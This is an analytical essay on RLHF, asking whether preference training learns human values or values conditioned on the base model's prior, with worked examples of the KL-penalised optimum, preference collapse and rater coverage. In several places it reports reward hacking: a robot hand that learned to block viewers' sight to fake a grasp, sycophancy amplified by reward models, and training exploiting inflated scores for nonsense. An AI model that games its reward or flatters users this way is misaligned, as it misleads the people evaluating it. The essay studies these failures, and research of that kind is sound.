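# Whether RLHF learns human values or only human values conditional on the model's own biases

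## How RLHF works and what the claim says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer. People compare answers that a language model has written, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. The method took its present form in a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, whose programs learned Atari games from people's choices between clips of play. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have since used it on their chat models, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still describes it as the dominant way of training on human preferences. Developers now use it alongside other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

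RLHF is appealing because people can often recognise a good answer even when they could not write one or give a formula for one. But the people who rate the answers are not the only source of what the method teaches. Language models write the answers being compared and supply the starting weights of the scoring network, and the final round of training penalises departure from a language model. So even if people made every choice in the data, the result may not reflect what those people value.

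### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a base model, a network pretrained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers usually fine-tune it first on examples of requests and good replies, because a base model tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Then they collect comparisons, in which the model generates two or more answers to a prompt and a rater picks the best one.

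Developers prefer to take these answers from the model being trained or from closely related models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's handbook on the method, explains that models differ in their writing patterns, so comparisons between answers in a related model's style work better in later training. Lambert also points out that a choice between two wrong answers is still usable data. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer. One early project at Anthropic used an eight-step scale, but the developers reduced each rating to a simple choice between the two answers before training.

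From these choices the developers fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the numbers to the choices. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

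Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored response's chance to 73 percent, a lead of two points to 88 percent and a lead of three points to 95 percent. Fitting the reward model means choosing the weights that make the raters' choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). A pair contributes 0.13 to the loss if the network scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below, so most of the learning comes from pairs that the network gets badly wrong.

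The formula determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted choices. A score of 8 therefore means only that an answer should beat one with a score of 6 on the same prompt, not that it is good. The standard fit also treats disagreement between raters as chance. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which criticises this assumption, explains that it makes every choice a noisy sample of one stable preference, so that the noise averages out over enough choices.

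Developers usually build the reward model by copying the base model, or its fine-tuned version, and replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a number. Its weights still contain whatever the model learned in pretraining when training on comparisons begins.

In the last stage the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Unchecked, this process can settle on a narrow set of texts that score highly because of errors in the reward model. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the same model gave to it at the start. The model as it stood at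 the start is the reference model. Training then maximises the average, over the answers that the model generates, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The number β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. If training raises an answer's probability from 5 percent to 50 percent, the penalty each time the model gives that answer is β times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3β, and the extra reward has to outweigh it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model's probabilities on the chosen and rejected answers directly.

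### A prompt with four possible answers

To check the argument by hand, suppose a prompt has exactly four possible answers. The table lists the score raters would give each answer on the Bradley–Terry scale if they saw all four, and the answer's probability under the reference model.

| Answer | Raters' score | Probability under the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 |
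| C | 2 | 0.05 |
| D | 3 | 0 |

The model gives the worst answer 70% of the time and never gives the best one, D. Its average score is 0.35, whereas a model that always gave D would score 3. Setting D's probability to exactly zero is an idealisation. Zhao notes that language models usually give some probability to every word, though the probability of a whole answer can be astronomically small. D stands for answers so unlikely that a developer who samples a handful per prompt will not come across them.

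Suppose the developers draw two answers independently for each comparison and collect 1,000 pairs. In about 555 pairs the two answers are the same, so the rater's choice provides no information. About 350 pairs set A against B, 70 set A against C, 25 set B against C, and none contain D. Because an answer with a one-point lead wins 73 percent of the time, raters choose B over A in about 256 of the 350 pairs and A over B in about 94. These raters err only at random, so on average their choices follow what they value. Real raters may do worse, so the word "values" needs some care.

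### Values, verdicts and scores

People who speak of RLHF "learning human values" may mean any of three things by "human values". The first is what people value, the standard by which an answer is good in their own eyes, whether or not anyone has asked them. The second is a verdict, which is what one rater said about two given texts, on one occasion, under the developer's instructions. The third is the score, the number that the reward model outputs for a text. In the four-answer example, people value D most and no verdict covers D, but the reward model will still output a score for D because it does so for any text.

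*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formal account of how a rater's values relate to their feedback. In this account, the rater has desires that match some reward function, and the feedback is a function of the rater, the examples and some random noise. The paper adds that reality departs from this account in several ways. In one of its examples, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because their feedback rewarded what looked like a grasp from one angle, even though they wanted an actual grasp.

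Such gaps can come from ordinary errors in judgement as well as missing information. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that cognitive biases can lead people to choose something other than what they intend. It proposes estimating how rational a rater is likely to be on each comparison and weighting the comparison accordingly, so that the reward model comes closer to the preference the person would express without the bias.

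The method in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* presupposes that there is a preference behind the verdict to recover.

A rater's verdict may sometimes have very little preference behind it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. The paper places raters' responses on a spectrum from no preference to a settled preference. In its analysis of two preference datasets, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. These large shifts came from changing the raters while the answers being rated stayed the same. They are evidence that verdicts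 are an unreliable guide to values, but they don't show what part the model plays.

It also matters whose values the verdicts should represent. Coyne separates three roles for raters. Developers may use raters to extend their own judgement to cases they have no time to decide, in which case a rater who departs from the developer's view has made a mistake. They may treat verdicts as evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may give a representative group of raters the authority to settle how the model should behave. In this third role, the verdict does not have to match a prior standard, so the gap between value and verdict narrows for the answers that raters saw, but not for D, which they never judged. In practice the roles overlap. OpenAI selected raters for its early instruction-following models partly by their agreement with its researchers, as Casper and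 colleagues report, so "human values" in that data already leaned towards the researchers' own.

A reward model's scores also don't always match the raters' choices. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) puts the agreement between reward models and people at roughly 60 to 75 percent in the literature of the time, where guessing would give 50. In the four-answer example, even a reward model with exactly the right scores would match the raters' choices between A and B only 73 percent of the time, because those choices vary. Low agreement may therefore come from a bad reward model or from close calls, and the percentage alone isn't enough to determine which. High agreement is evidence only about the kinds of answers in the test. The paper accordingly treats a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture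 of human values.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that RLHF learns human values only conditional on the model's biases is at bottom a claim about a swap. Keep the raters, their instructions and their values as they are, and put a different language model into the pipeline. If the result changes, then part of what training taught came from the model. "Bias" here means any systematic tendency that the preference data did not put there, and it implies no fault. Four premises support the claim:

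1. Training keeps the reference model's prior. The final model's probabilities depend on those of the reference model as well as on the reward.
2. Raters judge only what a model wrote. Their verdicts cover the answers in the comparison set and are silent on the rest.
3. The reward model fills gaps with tendencies of its base model. Where the comparisons leave a score open, the network still outputs one, and its earlier training helps to determine which.
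4. The text itself affects the verdict. A model's wording, length or confident tone can change which answer a rater picks, even where the substance is the same.

Each premise supports the conclusion independently. That training keeps the prior follows from the mathematics of the KL penalty, because in the exact solution the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times a factor that grows with the reward. This would hold even if the reward model were perfect. Whether raters see only model-written answers depends on how the comparison data is collected. Casper and colleagues assume they do in their formal account, where the examples come from the base model, but Zhao lists other sources for the rejected answer in a pair, including earlier versions of the model, generators built to produce bad answers, and people.

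The other two premises need to be tested with experiments. Casper and colleagues note, for instance, that models after RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that raters may reward the confidence. A formula can't show how often this happens or how much it changes the result.

Lambert and colleagues raised an early version of the question about base models in 2023. Their paper traces RLHF back through economics, control theory and philosophy, and lists the unstated assumptions it picked up along the way. One is that a reward model's preferences come only from the data developers collected for it. They doubted this because a reward model starts as a language model and may keep that model's social biases. They asked how the choice of base model influences every aspect of a reward model, and whether it affects which parts of the preference data the reward model learns. They also asked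 whether changing the base model could solve some problems that developers try to solve with more data.

Lambert and colleagues proposed treating the base model as an independent variable but ran no such experiment, and few reward models were public at the time. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from different base models on the same data and found lasting differences in their values.

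### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that what RLHF learns depends to some degree on the model used. Any one of the four premises is enough to establish this, and the KL penalty alone makes it nearly undeniable, since developers add the penalty so that the reference model keeps shaping the result. The strong version is that the dependence is large and remains no matter how much data the same procedure collects.

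More data helps with some of these problems, such as the rarity of C. If the example had a million pairs instead of 1,000, about 95,000 of them would compare C with A or B, enough to estimate its score precisely. D would still appear in none. More comparisons also would not remove a bias that all the raters share, because the average would only settle more firmly on the biased answer. The KL penalty does not depend on the number of comparisons, so at a fixed β it would pull the policy toward the reference model as strongly as before.

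This establishes the "remains" part of the strong claim but not the "large" part, which depends on the value of β, how much better the unseen answers are, and how wrong the base model's guesses about them are. If D were only slightly better than C, its absence would make little difference.

The strong claim is also limited to "the same procedure". A developer who pays people to write answers, or who brings in answers from an unrelated model, has changed the procedure. If such a change worked, it would not refute the strong claim, but it would make it much less worrying.

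A more radical view holds that people have no values apart from the ones a procedure elicits. Lambert and colleagues report that some behavioural economists have argued in this direction, treating preferences as a tool for summarising dispositions, norms and duties. Someone who accepts this view can still agree that different models lead to different results, but cannot call any of the results a distortion, because on this view there are no independent values to distort. As a complaint about RLHF, the strong claim therefore assumes that such values exist.

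Ghafouri and colleagues have doubts about raters' responses, but they think elicited preferences can be meaningful. They list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits with the person's related attitudes. People who had never rated an answer could have a preference for D over C that shows all of these signs, but no number of comparisons among A, B and C would record it.

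## How training mixes the reward with the model's prior

Suppose the reward model gave every answer, including D, exactly the score raters would give it. If training from different reference models still led to different results, the difference could only come from those reference models.

### The exact solution

For one prompt, the training objective is the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π. A substitution is enough to find the π that maximises it. Define a candidate distribution

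π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If this replaces r(y) in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest only at π = π\*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) relies on the same identity. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics, where it is called the Gibbs distribution. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum. For both methods, the result assumes that the network can represent any distribution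 and that training finds the maximum, which real training only approximates.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another gives the odds between them:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The trained model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. In the four-answer example with β = 1, the factors for A, B, C and D are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.1. The last column of the table applies the same factors to a reference model that gives all four answers equal probability.

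| Answer | Raters' score | Reference model | After training | After training from a uniform reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

Both trained columns use the same raters and scores. Starting from the original reference model, training raises the average score from 0.35 to 0.81, but the worst answer, A, is still the most common, so a system that always output its most probable answer would give A every time. Starting from the uniform reference, the average score after training is 2.49.

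Training stops at an average reward of 0.81, although always giving C would score 2, because the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model's prior. If the model always gave C, the penalty would be the logarithm of 1/0.05, about 3.0, and the objective would be −1.0. At the optimum, the penalty is only 0.25, so the objective is 0.56.

No reward can lift D, because any multiple of zero is zero. Suppose instead that the reference model gives D a probability of 0.001, taken from A. At β = 1 D ends up at about 1 percent. At β = 0.25 it reaches about 50 percent, with C at 46. So a weaker penalty can rescue a good answer that the reference model rarely gives, but the β required depends on how rare the answer is. D overtakes C when its one-point lead, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. With D at 0.001 that happens once β falls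 below about 0.26. With D at one in a million, β has to fall below 0.09. (Raters are also unlikely to have judged an answer that rare, which is a separate problem.)

### Which features training can change

The same formula predicts how training changes any property of the answers that one can measure, such as their length or whether they contain an apology. Call the property g(y) and write λ for 1/β, so that λ rises as the penalty weakens. Differentiating the logarithm of π\*(y) with respect to λ gives r(y) minus the average reward. Each answer's probability therefore grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its score lies above or below the current average. Summing over answers,

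d/dλ E[g] = E[g · (r − E[r])] = Cov(g, r)

where the averages and the covariance are those of the optimal model at that value of λ. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to score higher, and zero if the feature never varies. If every answer a model gives is in formal English, training cannot make it less formal, however much raters would have liked that.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this result that compares the trained model with the base model. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the base model's answers that have it. Suppose a feature adds one point to an answer's average score. If half of the base model's answers have it, its share initially rises by 25 percentage points per unit of λ. If one answer in a hundred has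 it, its share initially rises by about one point. So equally strong rater preferences for a feature will change two models at different rates if the feature is more common in one base model's answers than in the other's, unless the two shares give the same p(1 − p).

The covariance also explains side effects. Suppose raters care only about accuracy. Training on accuracy will make a model's answers longer if its accurate answers tend to be long, and shorter if they tend to be short, so the change in length isn't evidence of what raters think about length.

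Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction on sycophancy, which in their experiments meant agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The researchers then drew several answers per prompt from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the best score. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average, and rarer where correcting responses did. This supports the prediction about direction, although picking the best of several samples is a different procedure from training with a KL penalty, and the covariance formula they prove for it is similar but not the same.

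### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treated the reference model's part in the result as a defect. They were interested in questions on which people reasonably differ, and wanted a model's answers to divide in the same proportions as people's preferences. For two answers, they rewrote the optimum as

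p(y₁) = p_ref(y₁) · p_reward(y₁) / [p_ref(y₁) · p_reward(y₁) + p_ref(y₂) · p_reward(y₂)]

At β = 1 and with a perfect reward, p_reward(y₁) is the share of people who would choose y₁ over y₂. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer a recommendation of coffee to one of tea. If the reference model recommends coffee over tea 80:20, multiplying its probabilities by these shares gives 0.56 for coffee and 0.06 for tea, so the trained model recommends coffee about 90 percent of the time. With a 20:80 reference, the products are 0.14 and 0.24, and the trained model recommends coffee about 37 percent of the time. The trained model matches the 70:30 split in human preferences only if the reference is 50:50.

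As the reference model becomes more lopsided, people's preferences have less effect. A reference of 99:1 in favour of tea leaves coffee with a probability of about 2 percent, even though 70 percent of people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues called the extreme case preference collapse. To see whether it occurs, they generated two responses to each prompt in a dataset and compared the responses' probabilities under the reference model. With both Meta's Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response usually had nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is responsible, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer texts generally have far smaller probabilities.

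This measurement is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares particular texts, whereas people's preferences are mostly about what a text recommends, and a text can recommend tea in thousands of ways. If raters score all wordings of the same recommendation alike, the two-answer formula applies to the total probability of recommending tea and the total probability of recommending coffee. Those totals could be nearly equal even if any two sampled texts have very different probabilities.

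Replacing the KL divergence with another standard measure of distance does not remove the problem. Xiao and colleagues considered the f-divergences, a large family that includes KL. All of them depend on the ratio between the trained probability and the reference probability. Training therefore sets a ratio for each reward score, and an answer's final probability is that ratio times its reference probability, as with KL. A different divergence only changes how steeply the ratio rises with the reward.

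They then asked which penalty would make the model give each answer with probability proportional to exp(r), as matching preferences requires under the Bradley–Terry model. They solved a differential equation to show that the penalty must be log π(y), apart from terms that make no difference. The objective becomes the average of r(y) − log π(y), which is the average reward plus the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. They call this preference matching. It is equivalent to the usual objective with a uniform reference and β = 1, so in the four-answer example it produces the last column of the table.

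On actual language models it worked badly. The matched OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,343.56, against about 7 after standard RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, and it is low for fluent text. A sample from the matched Llama-2-7B just repeats the word "thank". One cause, Xiao and colleagues suggest, is that OPT can choose from 50,272 tokens at every step and almost all of the resulting strings are meaningless, but a reward model may still give them passable scores.

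Their remedy applies the entropy term only to answers whose reference probability is above a threshold, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. In the four-answer example, a threshold of 1 percent would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and D would stay at zero. The reference model's probabilities still determine which answers pass the threshold, but no longer affect how those answers are weighted.

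Xiao and colleagues took pairs of responses and computed the KL divergence between the language model's split and the reward model's split. With conditional matching, it fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1. The gain for Llama at β = 0.1 was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33 at best. These figures measure agreement with a reward model, so they show agreement with people only to the extent that the reward model is right. Matching also had drawbacks that one would not expect from the theory. In the Llama comparison at β = 1, the matched model's answers were longer, averaging 254 tokens against 108, and had lower entropy, 0.79 against 1.05, even though the method had added entropy to the objective to spread answers out.

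Later papers use "preference collapse" more loosely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) applies it to training without a KL penalty, where the optimum is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Xiao and colleagues also derive that result, but their criticism was of the reference model in the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to maximizing average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found a related problem in multiple-choice questions. After preference training, models put most of their probability on one option whether or not it was correct. Further fine-tuning reduced the gap between their confidence and their accuracy from 14–20 percent to 2–7 percent.

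*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) is more cautious. It divides the gap between how concentrated a model's answers are and how concentrated people's are into two parts. One comes from imperfect fitting, which more data can shrink under suitable conditions, and the other is built into the objective and can remain even with unlimited data. The paper leaves open whether the objective makes answers more concentrated than people's, because that depends on the reward, the reference and the human answers being matched. In the four-answer example, for instance, training from the original reference spreads the answers more evenly than before, and more evenly than preference matching would. The result is still wrong about which answers are good, so "collapse" is a poor name for the general problem.

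Answering in proportion to preferences may not always be desirable. If 70 percent of raters recognise the correct answer to a factual question, the model should not be wrong 30 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and ask for matching only on prompts where the answer is a matter of opinion. Even there, a person might prefer one reply that mentions both coffee and tea. But the KL optimum can be wrong even if proportionality is not the goal. With the 20:80 reference, the trained model recommends the less popular drink 63 percent of the time, which neither matches preferences nor favours the most popular answer.

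### The case for keeping the prior

Tomasz Korbak and co-authors argued in 2022 that the reference model belongs in the result. They read the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior, which is the reference model updated on what people like. On this reading, the KL penalty replaces a search for the single best text with the sensible question of which texts are probable, given that they should also be good.

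Their argument is most convincing when the reward leaves a lot unspecified. If a reward gives one point to any text that mentions rain, then without a penalty, a grammatical sentence about rain is as good as the word "rain" typed forty times. With the penalty, texts that earn the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, so the fluent sentence stays far more likely than the forty repetitions. Xiao and colleagues' failed attempt is evidence for this view, since the prior they removed turned out to have kept the text readable.

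The comparison with Bayes' rule is imperfect because β alone sets the weight of the reward in RLHF, however many comparisons are collected. With enough evidence, two people who update by Bayes' rule come to agree even if they started from different priors, but two developers with different reference models could collect comparisons forever and still end up with different trained models.

A language model's prior probability for a text reflects how often such text follows such a prompt in its training data. This is good evidence about grammar and decent evidence about many facts, but much poorer evidence about whether people would value the answer. In the example, A's probability of 0.70 doesn't show that A is a good answer. The penalty uses the same β to preserve the model's grammar and its tendency to recommend tea.

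The prior's value therefore depends on the model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about planning tasks, where the penalty preserved useful variety when the base model was already capable but could hold back learning when it was weak. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what a language model is for. Someone who wants it to model the range of things people might reasonably write has reason to stay near the original distribution, while someone who wants the best available answer can treat the penalty as a stopgap and would rather reward fluency and variety directly.

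### What a smaller β does

If the prior is the problem, the obvious response is to lower β. In the table's example, 70 percent of people prefer coffee. The table shows how often the trained model recommends it for different reference models and values of β.

| β | Reference 80:20 for coffee | Reference 50:50 | Reference 20:80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 84% | 58% |
| 0.1 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

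At β = 1, the choice of reference model moves the result by 53 percentage points. At β = 0.1, the choice hardly matters, but the result no longer reflects the 30 percent of people who prefer tea. This is fine if the aim is to give the most popular answer, but not if it is to reflect how people differ. No single β gives 70 percent with all three reference models.

The values of β in the table can be interpreted only because the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a β reported for one reward model does not carry over to another.

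If raters like two answers equally, the exponential factor in the odds formula is 1 at any β, so lowering β also leaves their relative probability where the reference model put it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) examine cases of this kind in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They show that with a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, the distribution that training aims for tends to be concentrated, and that reversing the direction of the KL divergence does not prevent this.

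A small β does the most harm when the reward contains errors. Suppose D keeps its reference probability of 0.001, and we add a fifth text to the four-answer example, a piece of nonsense with a reference probability of one in a million that the reward model mistakenly scores at 6. At β = 1, the nonsense appears about 0.02 percent of the time. At β = 0.25, the value that raised D to 50 percent before, the nonsense appears about 99 percent of the time and D falls below 1 percent. The formula applies the same calculation to a rare, excellent answer and a rare text with an inflated score, so a developer cannot use β to let in only the excellent answer.

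A large β does not guarantee safety either. A learned reward always has some error, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve.

Real networks may be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that in this case a small β pushes training towards whatever narrow set of high-scoring answers the network can produce, because any gain in reward eventually outweighs distance from the base model. Experiments on reasoning tasks suggest that raising β only partly prevents this narrowing. In *ARMOR* (2026), which tracked the KL divergence in both directions, a larger β sharply reduced the divergence that training penalises but had much less effect on the reverse.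 The reverse divergence is high when the trained model has dropped answers that the reference model used to give, so a strong penalty can keep a model close to its reference by the measure in the objective while the model still loses part of the reference's range. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trained models on mathematics, raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but left accuracy substantially lower than the paper's own method did.

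### Base-model biases after preference training

Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to What?*, studied how preference training affects social bias in small models. They trained Llama 3 8B with three preference methods on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. To test for covert bias, they gave the model messages in African American English and Standard American English, without mentioning race, and measured which personality traits and occupations it associated with the speaker. To test for overt bias, they used prompts that mentioned race. In most cases, training made both kinds of bias worse or left them about the same.

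A fuller version from 2025 makes the milder claim that the covert pattern barely changed under any of the three methods, while the overt one was easier to shift. Barnhart and colleagues also trained a second base model, Mistral 7B, on the same comparisons. Mistral's covert pattern was clearly different from Llama's before this training and largely stayed the same afterward. This is close to the swap of base models that the claim about RLHF calls for, and the difference between the models survived.

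The covert pattern survived all three methods, including ORPO, which has no reference model in its objective. The starting weights can evidently preserve a bias without a KL penalty, so the experiment does not show that the penalty was responsible. The covariance result suggests another reason, which Barnhart and colleagues did not test directly. If the preferred and rejected answers in the data rarely differed in how they treated speakers of a dialect, the reward carried little information about that treatment. Translating the training data into African American English shifted the model's associations, but the overall pattern persisted, perhaps because the translation changed the dialect of the examples without adding new differences for raters to choose between.

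## Answers that raters never see

Training can leave a good answer rare even when its score is correct. Developers also have to estimate the scores from raters' comparisons, and raters can compare only the answers they see. Coverage is how well those comparisons include the answers whose value matters.

### What comparisons can determine

Suppose that all raters share one Bradley–Terry score and that every answer to a prompt has some chance of appearing in a comparison. As comparisons accumulate, the share of raters who choose y₁ over y₂ settles at σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). Inverting σ gives the difference between the scores:

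r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log( share choosing y₁ / share choosing y₂ )

If raters choose C over A 88 percent of the time, C's score lead over A is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Unlimited comparisons therefore recover every score up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant does not affect the trained model. Raters don't need to see every pair, because C's lead over B plus B's lead over A equals C's lead over A.

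This formula does not include the model that wrote the answers. That model affects how often each pair comes up, and so how precise the estimates are after a given number of comparisons. In the four-answer example, with 1,000 pairs from the reference model, the standard error of C's lead over A is about 0.29 points. Using a model that gave A, B and C equally often would cut the error to 0.15, as would collecting about four times as many pairs from the reference model. With a million pairs from the reference model, the error falls below 0.01.

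Given enough data, two developers with different models would thus arrive at the same reward. Under these conditions the strong claim is false for the reward, but it can still be true of the final model because of the KL penalty.

These conditions are hard to meet for two reasons. First, raters who disagree do not share a single score, a problem covered in the next section. Second, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, so raters can compare only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. A reward model therefore has to generalize from the texts raters judged to others that share features with them.

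### Rare and missing answers

If D's reference probability in the four-answer example is 0.001 instead of zero, a dataset of 1,000 pairs contains about two pairs with D on average, and roughly one such dataset in seven contains none. Even two pairs are too few to estimate D's score well. D wins both about 85 percent of the time, and then no finite score fits best, because raising D's score always makes the two wins more probable. If D instead wins one comparison with A and loses another, the best fit gives D the same score as A, the worst answer. Either way, the reward model's score for D is an extrapolation that depends mostly on the base model's earlier training, which a later section discusses.

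One measure of coverage is an answer's probability in the model that training aims for, divided by its probability in the comparison set. The higher this ratio, the more training relies on an answer that raters have rarely judged. If D has a probability of 0.001 in the comparison set and the scores are correct, its ratio is about 11 at β = 1. At β = 0.25, where D makes up half of the trained model's answers, the ratio is about 500. Lowering β to make D more common therefore makes the result depend far more on D's score, which has the least evidence behind it.

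Showing raters more answers per prompt is a slow way to include rare good ones. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a learner that picks a good answer from several written by the reference model. They treat each answer as either good or bad and assume that the reference model gives a good one with probability at least γ on almost every prompt. On those prompts, (1/γ) · log(1/ε) answers are enough to include a good one with probability 1 − ε. If D is the only good answer and has probability 0.001, a 95 percent chance of including it takes about 3,000 answers to the same prompt, whereas raters usually see between two and four. The minimum probability γ is an assumption of the theory, so the result isn't evidence that a particular model meets it.

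### Collecting comparisons in rounds

Developers often collect comparisons on the current model's own answers, train on them, and then collect more from the updated model. This process, called on-policy collection, provides comparisons that training needs, because the updated model gives answers that are rare or absent in the older ones.

New rounds are good at correcting scores that are too high. If the reward model overrates a nonsense answer, training makes that answer more common, so raters see it in the next round and reject it, and its score falls. Scores that are too low don't get this correction. Suppose D starts at 0.1 percent and β = 1. If the scores are correct, one round of training raises D to about 1.1 percent, and the next 1,000 pairs include it about 22 times instead of twice. But if the first reward model gives D the same score as A, training makes D rarer, and the next 1,000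 pairs include it about once.

Even with correct scores, D's gain depends on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference. If the reference is always the original model, D stays at 1.1 percent in further rounds, because that is the optimum. If each round instead penalises departure from the latest model, the gains compound. Starting from one in a million, D then needs four rounds to reach 0.1 percent and eleven to overtake C. Raters will probably not see D in the early rounds, so its rise depends on a score that no comparison has tested.

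A theory of on-policy collection comes from Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They analyse a version of DPO in which the current model writes each new batch of pairs while the penalty continues to refer to the original model. They reject the moving reference because its compounding eventually leaves only the highest-scoring answer. Their main assumptions are:

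- All choices follow one Bradley–Terry score, and whoever labels the pairs follows its probabilities exactly.
- A weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer is enough to describe how the target model differs from the reference model.
- The target model's answers vary in every one of those features.
- Coverage worsens in a regular way as the sampling model moves away from the target.

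Here C, the coverage number, is the worst-case ratio between how much the features vary under the target and how much they vary under a sampling model that may be as far from the target as the starting model is. R is the largest allowed distance between the starting model and the target, and ε is the acceptable error. Up to constants, and with scores of bounded size, any method that learns only from the starting model's pairs needs at least C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. On-policy training needs about R²/ε² or C · log(R/ε), whichever is larger, leaving out some smaller factors. If C is 1,000, R is 7 and ε is 0.01, these formulas give 10 million comparisons for learning only from the starting model's pairs and 490,000 for on-policy training.

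Less data is needed because a large enough first batch brings the model closer to the target, where coverage is better, so the next batch is more informative. Each batch must still exceed a size threshold that grows with C, so a poor starting model still requires a lot of data.

The bound is more about efficiency than about human values. In this theory, on-policy training reaches the KL-penalised optimum from the previous section faster, but that optimum still depends on the reference model. The second assumption also guarantees that whatever raters reveal about the features of common answers applies correctly to rare ones, which is what is in doubt for D.

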